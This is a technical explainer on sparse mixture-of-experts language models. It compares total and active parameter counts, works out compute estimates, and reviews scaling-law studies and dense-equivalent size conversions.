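# Total and active parameters as indicators of capability and risk in sparse AI models

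## Why a sparse model has two sizes

A sparse language model stores many more parameters (or weights, the numbers a model learns in training) than it uses on any one piece of text. The usual sparse design is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which a small component called the router sends each token (a unit of text, often part of a word) through a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. Such a model has two sizes: its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to compute one token. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, so its two sizes are the same.

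Developers of sparse models commonly publish both figures, often in the model's name. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has about 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones, so it is very large by the first count but mid-sized by the second. For years parameter count served as a rough measure of a model's capability, and some AI laws still refer to it. It therefore matters which of the two figures, if either, still indicates capability.

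### From text to a prediction

A language model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. In Mixtral 8x7B, a sparse model released by the French company Mistral AI in December 2023, this table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The vector for each token in the text passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mixtral. This design is called the transformer. Each layer does two kinds of work (Deng, 2026, *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*). Attention lets a token's vector take in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into the model's prediction of the next token, which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

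Training consists of making such predictions on existing text and correcting the parameters. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Giving the right token a probability of 22% produces a loss of about 1.5 on that token, and a probability of 100% produces a loss of zero. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves it slightly.

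### One mixture-of-experts layer

In each layer of a dense transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral, which leaves attention unchanged but replaces the feed-forward network in each layer with eight networks that have the same shape but different learned weights.

A token's vector, x, enters the expert part of the layer as 4,096 numbers. The router is a single matrix, and multiplying x by it yields eight scores, one for each expert. The layer keeps the two highest. A function called softmax turns those two scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2 and 1, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The two chosen experts each process x and produce a vector of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results. If experts 3 and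 6 had the top scores, the output would be:

y = 0.73 × E₃(x) + 0.27 × E₆(x)

The other six experts do nothing for this token. In the next layer a new router scores eight new experts.

*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2024) describes experts that each consist of three matrices. Two of them each widen the vector, from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 in Mixtral. The expert applies a simple nonlinear function to one of the widened vectors, then multiplies it by the other, entry by entry. The third matrix shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers.

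Without correction, a router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn little. The older remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but too large a penalty can make the model worse. For DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) relied mainly on a different method, which adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the method lowers that number for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The adjustment affects only which experts run, not the weights used to combine their outputs.

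Jiang and colleagues found no obvious division of labour by subject among Mixtral's experts, despite the name. Texts from biology and philosophy went to much the same mix of experts. Routing followed syntax more than topic, and indentation in computer code, for instance, always went to the same experts. DeepSeek found clearer differences between domains in its own model when it balanced the load with its own method. In both models the set of active parameters changes from token to token, so Mixtral's 13 billion active parameters are not a smaller model that could be cut out of the larger one. A long text will use many more of the experts than any single token does.

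### Counting Mixtral's parameters

Mixtral's published dimensions are enough to calculate both of its sizes. Each expert has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 parameters, about 58.7 million each, for a total of 176.2 million. With eight experts in each of 32 layers, the model has 45.1 billion expert parameters. Each token uses two of the eight experts in every layer, or 11.3 billion expert parameters.

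Every token uses the rest of the model. Attention has 41.9 million parameters per layer, and the vocabulary table and the final output matrix have 131 million each. The routers are tiny.

| Part of Mixtral 8x7B | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45.10 | 11.27 |
| Attention | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Vocabulary table and output matrix | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Routers and scaling factors | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
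| Whole model | 46.70 | 12.88 |

The sums agree with the 46.7 billion and 12.9 billion in Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023).

The "7B" in Mixtral 8x7B is the approximate size of a model with one expert per layer, which would have 5.6 billion parameters in its experts and 1.6 billion in its shared parts, or 7.2 billion in total. The name is misleading because multiplying 7 billion by eight, to get 56 billion, counts the attention and vocabulary parameters eight times, though Mixtral stores them once. Sebastian Raschka gives the general rule that a model with S shared parameters and eight experts of P parameters each has S + 8P parameters in total, of which S + 2P are active if two experts run. The shared parameters keep the ratio of total to active parameters below four to one, and in Mixtral it is 3.6 to one.

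Developers count active parameters differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes the output matrix but leaves out the vocabulary table at the input, because the model only looks up one row of that table and multiplies nothing by it. Mistral AI's figure of 12.9 billion includes both. The choice makes little difference for a large model, but gpt-oss-20b would go from 3.6 to 4.2 billion active parameters under Mistral AI's convention.

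### The falling activation ratio

The activation ratio is active parameters divided by total parameters, and a lower ratio means a sparser model. The word "sparsity" has several definitions. The chart page *MoE Model Sparsity* plots two, one based on parameters and one on the number of experts. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a third, the total number of experts divided by the number in use, so a higher figure means a sparser model.

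The figures below come from the developers' reports. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the active count for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July 2026 model. The last column excludes shared experts, which some models run on every token in addition to the experts the router picks.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Activation ratio | Experts picked per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 46.7B | 12.9B | 27.6% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
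| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671B | 37B | 5.5% | 8 of 256 (3.1%) |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04T | 32B | 3.1% | 8 of 384 (2.1%) |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | 16 of 896 (1.8%) |

*B = billion, T = trillion.*

From Mixtral to Kimi K2, total size grew 22-fold and active size grew 2.5-fold, so the ratio of active to total parameters fell almost ninefold. Developers can increase total size this much because experts hold nearly all the parameters, and adding experts barely changes the computation per token. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a project that increased a planned model from 360 billion to 535 billion total parameters while keeping about 23 billion active. Experts held roughly 97% of the parameters in the 360-billion version.

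Kimi K3 departs slightly from the trend. It uses a smaller share of its experts for each token than K2 did, yet its activation ratio is higher. The dimensions on the *Kimi K3* model card imply that the experts available to the router hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, of which a token uses about 49 billion. More than half of the 104 billion active parameters must therefore lie in parts that every token shares, such as attention and the two shared experts. The experts' share of active parameters was already falling in earlier models, from 88% in Mixtral to about 62% in DeepSeek-V3. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.3 billion expert parameters in a single layer of DeepSeek-V3. At that size, the nine experts that a token uses in each layer total about 23 billion of the model's 37 billion active parameters.

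An outsider who knows only the total size and the number of experts can thus badly misjudge the number of active parameters. Before Moonshot AI released the details, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, half the true figure. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives exactly 50 billion, but this treats the whole model as if it consisted of experts.

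### From active parameters to training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single multiplications or additions, that a developer spends on training a model. A short formula approximates it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The appendix to *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, derives the 6 by following one weight through the processing of one token. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies the weight by its input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which traces the error from the output back through the layers. This takes about twice as much computation, adding four FLOP, because each weight takes part in two calculations, one to find how the weight should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer.

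Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this rule for dense models, where all the parameters count. In an MoE model, an expert the router doesn't select for a token does no multiplication for it in the forward or backward pass, so the active count replaces the total. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) applies the same principle in counting FLOP directly from model dimensions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sum includes only the eight selected experts out of 128 in each layer.

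DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters instead would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K2 therefore took slightly less computation to train than V3, although it has about 50% more total parameters.

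The formula leaves out the computation attention uses to compare each token with those before it. This grows with the length of the text, without any increase in the number of parameters. *CWM* puts the extra computation at 6 × text length × vector width × number of layers for each training token. For Mixtral, this adds about 4% when the training texts are 4,096 tokens long, and a third at 32,768 tokens, the longest that Mixtral accepts. Kimi Team encountered the same effect when designing K2. At a length of 128,000 tokens, doubling the attention heads (the parallel units that make the comparisons) from 64 to 128 would have raised the computation needed to run the model by 83%, with the same number of experts, so the team stayed with 64.

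### Why one number used to be enough

For a dense model, a single parameter count fixes both the storage it needs and, apart from attention over long texts, the arithmetic per token. Together with the number of training tokens it also gives the training compute. Kaplan and colleagues showed that the count predicted loss as well. They trained dense transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting vocabulary tables, and found that loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

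L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the data. The law holds when neither training data nor training time is the limiting factor. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5%. The shape of the model had little effect. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The parameter count of a well-trained dense model is therefore enough to make a fair guess at its loss.

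Parameter count is only a rough guide to a dense model's capability, because data and training methods differ between developers. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the dense Mistral 7B scored 62.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Meta's dense Llama 2 13B, with nearly twice the parameters, scored 55.6%. Sparse models are harder to compare by size because each has two parameter counts, which can rank the same models in opposite orders. The sparse model Mixtral scored 70.6% on the same exam, about level with the 69.9% of the dense Llama 2 70B, although both of Mixtral's counts are below 70 billion and its active count is close to the size of Llama 2 13B.

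The two counts conflict more clearly for DeepSeek-V3, which has one eleventh as many active parameters as Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B but two thirds more total parameters. DeepSeek tested the two base models under the same conditions, and V3 scored higher on most benchmarks, including the mathematics test MATH (61.6 against 49.0). Llama scored higher on some others, including the reading test RACE-High (56.8 against 51.3). Ranking the models by total parameters would have predicted the overall winner, but they also differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot show how much of V3's advantage came from having more total parameters.

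More recent models do not rank in order of size either. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. At its release, the model ranked first or second among open-weight models (those with downloadable parameters) on most tests of coding and of multi-step tasks with tools. It had fewer active parameters than all but one of the models in the comparison. On the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it scored far below the best open-weight model.

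A model's total and active parameter counts together help predict its performance but don't fully determine it. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) trained small MoE models, holding total and active parameters approximately constant while varying depth, width and the number of experts. The models' losses differed by up to 2.7%, roughly half the improvement Kaplan and colleagues found from doubling the size of a dense model.

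## How total and active parameters each lower training loss

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate how total and active parameters each affect loss, so researchers have trained series of small models in which they control the two counts separately. Lowering the activation ratio reduces loss when training compute is held constant, but raises it when total parameters and training tokens are held constant. Both results follow from the rule that training compute is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Cutting active parameters reduces the compute needed per token, which helps only if the developer uses the saved compute to lower loss in another way, usually by training on more tokens.

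### A constant training budget

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained MoE models at five compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the total size and the share of experts left idle for each token, from zero (a dense model) to 98%. They fitted a smooth surface to the losses and found its lowest points.

At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, provided their total size could grow. As the share of idle experts rose, the best total size increased and the best active size decreased. With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 1 billion active parameters on about 167 billion tokens, or one with 500 million active parameters on about 333 billion. The sparser model is trained on twice as much text, and its additional idle experts give it room to store what it learns. Each level of sparsity still has a best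 total size. Above that size, the model has so many active parameters that the budget is too small to train it on enough text.

The result changes when total size is also held constant. A sparser model then has fewer active parameters and can compensate only by training on more tokens, so at some point further sparsity raises the loss. For models of up to about 500 million total parameters, a dense design was best at most budgets. For larger models some sparsity helped, but the best amount fell as the budget grew. (The paper's results and appendix both report this trend, though one line in its discussion states the opposite.) A likely reason is that with a large budget the model is already trained on plenty of text, so the developer gains more by using more of the parameters on each token.

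Abnar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L. With N for total parameters, D for training tokens and u for the share of experts in use, it is approximately:

L = 16,612 / N^0.596 + 5,456 / D^0.395 + 0.46 × u^0.167 + 17.3 / (u × N)^0.16 + 0.94

In this formula, the constant 0.94 is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The product u × N roughly estimates the active parameters, so the formula includes both total and active parameters. Total parameters lower the loss through the first term, tokens through the second, and active parameters through the fourth. The formula explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs used to fit it, but only 68% among models with 98% of their experts idle, which were excluded from the fit, so it is less reliable for sparser designs.

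### One law for active parameters, tokens and experts

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a more accurate formula to 270 training runs with up to 5 billion total parameters. Their models had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 experts per layer, where 1 means a dense model, and used one expert per token. The formula extends a law that Clark and colleagues had fitted in 2022 with the amount of training data held constant. With A for active parameters, D for training tokens and Ê for an adjusted number of experts, it is:

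L = a × Ê^δ × A^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

The letters a, b and c and the Greek letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. The adjustment behind Ê makes very large numbers of experts count for less, since each additional expert helps less than the one before. Once the number of experts is chosen, the formula becomes much simpler:

- Dense: L = 30.36 / A^0.1817 + 53.98 / D^0.1965 + 1.364
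- Eight experts: L = 21.83 / A^0.1676 + 119.9 / D^0.2338 + 1.364

The first term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the second is the loss added by its limited training data. Going from one expert to eight reduces the size term for models with up to about 14 billion active parameters, which covers all the runs. It also makes the data term fall faster as tokens increase, so a sparse model gains more from additional text than a dense one. The formula's typical error was only 0.004 on the 30 lowest-loss runs, which were left out of the fit.

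We can use the formula to compare models that have the same number of active parameters, total parameters, or both. A model with eight experts and 1 billion active parameters has about 5.1 billion parameters in total, according to Ludziejewski and colleagues' formulas for model size. The table compares this model with dense models that match its active or total count.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
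|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1B | 1B | 10B | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.65 |
| Eight experts | 5.1B | 1B | 10B | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.59 |
| Dense | 1B | 1B | 100B | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.44 |
| Dense | 5.1B | 5.1B | 20B | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.40 |
| Eight experts | 5.1B | 1B | 100B | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.36 |
| Dense | 5.1B | 5.1B | 100B | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.26 |

*B = billion. The rows with 100 billion tokens or a dense model of 5.1 billion parameters lie slightly outside the range of the runs.*

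The two rows for the sparse model have identical parameter counts, but their losses differ by 0.23. That is three times the gap between the sparse model and the dense 1-billion model when both train on 100 billion tokens. A dense model with the same active parameter count and a fifth of the total parameters reaches a lower loss than the sparse model if it trains on ten times as many tokens (2.44 against 2.59). Without the number of training tokens, we therefore cannot predict a model's loss from its total and active parameter counts, or even reliably tell which of two models has the lower loss.

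The same formula gives the separate effects of total and active parameters. For the sparse model trained on 100 billion tokens, doubling the number of experts raises total parameters to 9.7 billion and lowers the loss from 2.36 to 2.33, with almost no additional computation. Doubling the active parameters with eight experts raises the total to a similar 10.7 billion and lowers the loss more, to 2.29, but it also doubles the training compute. Within the original compute budget, this larger model can train on only 50 billion tokens, and its loss is about 2.34, close to the 2.33 from using the extra memory for more experts.

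### When a sparse model wins at equal memory

Sparse models may not waste memory, even though their experts occupy it whether or not a token uses them. Developers have often regarded these models as wasteful, but in the table the sparse model beats a dense model of the same total size at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ludziejewski and colleagues tested this directly with three models of 1.1 billion total parameters: a dense model, one with two experts and 709 million active parameters, and one with four experts and 426 million active parameters. Over a range of equal training budgets, the sparse models reached lower losses than the dense model. Once trained, they also needed 36% and 61% less computation per token, respectively.

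The sparse models won because they trained on more text. This advantage shrinks when the budget is large compared with the memory available. The researchers used their formula to find the best number of experts for three amounts of memory, those of a gaming graphics card, a data-centre chip and a server with eight such chips:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
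| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

At two bytes per parameter, 24 GB of memory holds at most 12 billion parameters. With 10²³ FLOP, even a dense model of that size can train on more than a trillion tokens. The data term in the loss is already small at that point, so the developer gets a lower loss by using every parameter on every token. Abnar and colleagues likewise found that, at a constant total size, larger compute budgets favour less sparse models.

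The numbers in the table are uncertain, because even the smallest budget it lists is about twice that of the largest run used to fit the formula. When Ludziejewski and colleagues refitted the formula to random subsets of their runs, the best active size for a 16-expert model at 10²² FLOP ranged from 5.9 to 32.9 billion parameters. The formula may also underrate sparse models, because it describes models that send each token to a single large expert, and later experiments found that several smaller experts work better.

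### Adding total parameters alone

Those later experiments better isolate the effect of total parameters. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion total parameters. For each active parameter count, they used the same number of training tokens, about 20 per active parameter. Training compute was therefore almost constant at each count, and only the number and size of the experts varied. They compared the losses directly across these models.

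In models with at least 50 million active parameters, the loss kept falling as total parameters grew, even when a model stored 128 times as many expert parameters as it used on each token. Li and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from dividing the feed-forward network into parts, as an MoE model does. They split a dense model's network into two, four or eight parts that all ran on every token, which left the total and active parameter counts unchanged. The loss got worse, so the gain must come from the additional parameters.

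The smallest models were an exception, since no sparse design beat a dense one at 10 million or 20 million active parameters. These models had trained on only a few hundred million tokens, so Li and colleagues repeated the runs with 20 times as much text for the 10-million models and 5 times as much for the 20-million ones. The results then resembled those at 50 million active parameters, where sparse models usually beat dense ones. Total parameters lower the loss only when there is enough text to train them, in line with the data term in Ludziejewski and colleagues' formula.

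How a developer divides the parameters among experts also affects training loss, though less. The best expert size depended mostly on the active count and hardly on the total, so a developer can best increase the total by adding experts of about the same size. Using part of the active parameters for a shared expert, as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 do, produced equal or slightly higher losses.

### Which count predicts loss better

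Liew and colleagues approached the question statistically. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens and tested how well each count alone predicted the loss. Total parameters explained 93% of the variation and active parameters 64%. Their preferred formula uses total parameters N, the number of experts per layer E and the number of experts each token uses, k:

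L ∝ N^−0.052 × E^0.023 × k^−0.018

Doubling total parameters lowers training loss by about 3.5% if the number of experts and the number each token uses stay the same. Doubling the number of experts each token uses lowers it by about 1.2%. Doubling the number of experts without increasing total parameters raises the loss by about 1.6%, because the rest of the model has to shrink to make room. Liew and colleagues therefore advise developers to fill the available memory first, and then to activate as many experts as their running costs allow.

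Liew and colleagues held the number of training tokens constant, so their models with more active parameters also received more training compute. This is why the advice seems to contradict the finding that sparser models are better at a constant training budget. Their percentages also don't give a general ranking of the two counts, because the share of variation a count explains depends on how widely it varies in the sample, and because models with larger totals tend to have larger active counts.

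A theoretical result gives active parameters the larger role. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, proved an upper limit on the average error of an MoE model that learns a smooth function from n examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is:

A^(−2β/d) + A/n + R/n

Here A is the number of active parameters, β measures how smooth the function is, and d is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. R accounts for learning where to send each token, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. Total parameters do not appear in the formula. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and real models can do much better. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents it as a conservative baseline and notes that any additional benefit must come from factors left out of the proof, such as experts specialising.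 The theorem is therefore compatible with the experiments, in which total parameters clearly help.

### Repeated text

The advantage of sparse models at a constant budget depends on having more text to train on. Good text is limited, so developers often train on the same text several times. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested how this repetition affects models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total. They kept the total number of training tokens at 20 per active parameter but drew them from smaller and smaller collections of text, so a model might see each passage once, 4 times, 32 times or more. They then measured the loss on text the models had never seen.

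Dense models got slightly worse at 8 repetitions and sharply worse beyond 64. Sparse models got noticeably worse at 4 repetitions. They remained better than dense models with the same number of active parameters up to 16 repetitions, but at 32 the dense models were better. The pattern was similar for web pages, scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedia articles. Quadrupling the training tokens to 80 per active parameter changed the pattern little.

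The damage from repetition depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters deteriorated at a rate between those of two sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters, although both sparse models had only 80 million active. Additional parameters help a model learn from new text, but they also help it memorise old text. When text was repeated many times, the loss on the training text fell almost to zero while the loss on new text rose. A very low training loss can therefore be a sign of memorisation, and only the loss on new text shows whether the model has learned anything general.

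Jha and colleagues found a probable cause in the router. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens kept the same top expert from one saved version of the model to the next. By the end, more than 95% did. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on roughly the same small share of the text. Repetition also made individual experts harder to replace. Switching off one expert raised the loss more in models trained on repeated text, especially those with many experts.

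Developers can limit the damage with dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs inside the network to zero during training. With strong dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. But strong dropout also raises the loss when the text is new, and none of the methods tested did as well as training on the same amount of new text. Predicting a sparse model's loss therefore requires knowing both the total number of training tokens and how many of them were unique.

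### The best design on a real cluster

All these comparisons measure the cost of training in FLOP, but developers pay for chips and time. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied the difference at Amazon. They first fitted a law to runs with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. With r for the activation ratio, and G for how many times narrower each expert is than the feed-forward network of a comparable dense model, it is:

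L = 8.46 / N^0.105 + 88.3 / D^0.207 + 0.183 / r^0.125 + 0.712 / (r^0.557 × N^0.170 × G^0.951) + 0.313

N and D again stand for total parameters and training tokens. With FLOP held constant, the law reproduced the result of Abnar and colleagues in larger models. Loss kept falling as the activation ratio decreased to about 1.5%, the lowest the law covers, so on paper the sparsest design was always the best.

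Very sparse models, however, use hardware inefficiently. A developer must spread the experts over many chips, and in every layer the chips must send tokens to the right experts and collect the results. Each expert also receives only a few tokens at a time, so its calculations are small and leave much of the chip idle. Sarkar and colleagues modeled these delays using measurements on Nvidia B200 chips. On 512 chips, their model predicted that the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one.

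They then combined the two models to find the best design for 32 chips and five days of training. Designs with activation ratios below 4% could not complete the planned 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. When each design instead trained on as many tokens as the chips could process in five days, the lowest activation ratio was no longer the best. The best design's predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. Sarkar and colleagues also tested the method by training models of up to 250 billion total parameters. As predicted, designs ranked differently by loss at equal hardware cost than at equal FLOP.

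A developer's choice of activation ratio therefore depends partly on its chips and the connections between them. Two developers with equally good training methods could choose different ratios for the same budget, so a lower ratio does not by itself indicate a more advanced model.

### How far the experiments fall short of released models

Recent models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V3 have activation ratios within the range that researchers have tested, but their sizes are far above the tested range. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, 35 times as many as the largest run used to fit Sarkar and colleagues' law and 11 times as many as their largest test runs. Its 104 billion active parameters are almost 40 times the largest active count used to fit the law. The models in *Slicing and Dicing* are smaller still, with at most 6.6 billion total parameters. DeepSeek-V3's training compute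 was about 3,300 times the largest budget that Abnar and colleagues used.

Released models are also trained on far more text for their size. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter and Kimi K2 on about 480, compared with about 20 in the experiments of Li and colleagues and at most about 70 in those of Ludziejewski and colleagues. More tokens should favour sparse models if the text is new, but the experiments on repetition suggest that they favour dense models if much of the text is repeated.

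The fitted laws of Abnar and colleagues and of Sarkar and colleagues imply opposite effects of sparsity at very large scale. As total parameters and tokens grow without limit, most terms in both laws shrink to zero, leaving a minimum loss that depends only on sparsity. In Abnar and colleagues' law, going from a dense model to one that uses 5% of its experts lowers this minimum from 1.40 to 1.22. In Sarkar and colleagues' law, going from a dense model to an activation ratio of 5% raises it from 0.50 to 0.58. The absolute values are not comparable because the two groups trained on different text. Both laws describe small models accurately, but Sarkar and colleagues caution that their data do not determine most of their law's constants individually, since different combinations fit almost equally well.

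## Converting a sparse model into an equivalent dense size

A single figure would make a sparse model easier to compare with dense ones, and the usual choice is its dense-equivalent size, the size of the dense model that would perform as well. The conversion depends on how we measure performance and on what we hold equal between the two models, such as training tokens or training compute. Researchers have fitted conversions to series of trained models, while many practitioners multiply total by active parameters and take the square root. These methods can give very different results. For DeepSeek-V3, the square root is 158 billion parameters, while one fitted law gives about 440 billion when extrapolated far beyond its data.

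### The effective parameter count

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, made the first systematic attempt. They trained 168 models with six active sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each size had a dense version and versions with 2 to 512 experts, under three kinds of router. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens and sent each token to one expert in every second layer. For the best router, which spreads tokens almost evenly over the experts, the fitted law is:

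log L = 1.104 − 0.082 log A − 0.108 log Ê + 0.009 log A log Ê

The logarithms are to base 10, and L, A and Ê again stand for the loss, the number of active parameters and the adjusted number of experts. Ê equals 1.85 for a dense model and cannot exceed 314, so adding experts eventually stops helping. The last term is positive, so extra experts help less as the number of active parameters grows.

To find the dense-equivalent size, we calculate the sparse model's loss and then look for the dense model with the same loss. Take 1.3 billion active parameters and 64 experts. The adjustment turns 64 into 53.8, and the law gives log L = 0.3117, a loss of 2.05. For a dense model, the law reduces to:

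log L = 1.0752 − 0.0796 log A

Setting this equal to 0.3117 gives log A = 9.59, or 3.9 billion parameters. Clark and colleagues call this the effective parameter count, and dense and sparse models follow the same power law when plotted against it. The figure is approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. Rounding in the 0.009 coefficient alone means it could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.7 billion.

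In this example, the experts triple the model's effective size. In a model with 15 million active parameters, the same 64 experts increase the effective size more than sixfold, to about 94 million parameters.

Clark and colleagues also rewrote the law in terms of computation per token and total parameters. In this form, nearly the same curve described models that used one, two or four experts per token, so the two counts almost determine the loss within one family of designs. Across a wider range of designs, Liew and colleagues found a 2.7% spread in loss at nearly constant counts. Under the dense law of Kaplan and colleagues, that spread corresponds to a difference of about 40% in size, so no conversion that uses only the two counts can be more precise than that.

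### The predicted end of the advantage

The law of Clark and colleagues implies that adding experts stops helping once a model has enough active parameters. Extra experts lower the loss only while −0.108 + 0.009 log A is negative, where A is the number of active parameters. This sum reaches zero at log A = 12, or a trillion active parameters. With unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues calculated a limit of 937 billion. For their other two routers, the limits were 85 billion and 83 billion.

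The largest models behind the fit had 1.3 billion active parameters, so the prediction extrapolates about 700-fold. It is also very sensitive to the coefficients. Changing 0.108 to 0.098 lowers the limit from a trillion to 77 billion, and changing it to 0.118 raises the limit to 13 trillion. As a check, Clark and colleagues trained one larger model with about 7 billion active parameters, 64 experts and one of the weaker routers. It still clearly beat a dense model of the same active size.

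A deeper problem is that every model was trained on the same 130 billion tokens. The smallest models therefore had about 8,700 tokens per active parameter and the largest had 100. A model at the predicted limit would have 0.14. Text per parameter became scarcer as models grew, so the law does not separate the effect of size from the effect of scarce text. Clark and colleagues saw signs of this in their smallest models. When they quadrupled the training tokens, loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for a model with 512 experts. They expected the limit to rise with more tokens.

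Later experiments that varied the number of training tokens found no such limit. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how best to split a training budget between model size and training tokens. Their formulas imply that, with 10²⁰ FLOP, a sparse model should do 38% less computation per token than a dense one and train on 35 billion tokens instead of 22 billion. A comparison at a constant number of tokens therefore leaves the sparse model undertrained. When Tian and colleagues scaled the tokens with the budget, sparse models beat dense ones at every budget they tried, by a margin that grew with the budget.

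The token count may not fully explain the limit, however. The joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, which includes tokens as a variable, still predicts the lower loss for eight experts at 937 billion active parameters, even with only 130 billion tokens. This prediction is also a huge extrapolation, but it suggests that the limit comes partly from the form of the equation and partly from the fixed amount of text.

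### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group compared compute instead of size. They define efficiency leverage as the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means the sparse model needs half as much compute. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the leverage is also roughly the ratio of the dense model's parameters to the sparse model's active parameters. Multiplying the active parameters by the leverage then gives an approximate dense-equivalent size.

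They trained more than 300 models and fitted a formula in which leverage depends on three things: the share of experts in use, u, the training compute, C, and a measure of how small the experts are, g:

leverage = 1 / (u + 0.016)^p

p = −1.23 + 0.0761 log₁₀ C + 0.117 log₂ g − 0.0167 (log₂ g)²

The paper does not fix the bases of the logarithms, but these reproduce its own predictions. To get g, we divide twice the width of a token's vector by the inner width of an expert. At g = 12, an expert is one sixth as wide as the vector. The last two terms of p are largest together at a g of about 11, so experts can be too small as well as too large. At g = 12, the formula gives these leverages:

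| Share of experts in use | Leverage at 10²⁰ FLOP | Leverage at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 |

Expert size matters less than the other two factors. Making experts six times as wide (g = 2) lowers the leverage at 3.1% and 10²² FLOP from 7.2 to 5.3.

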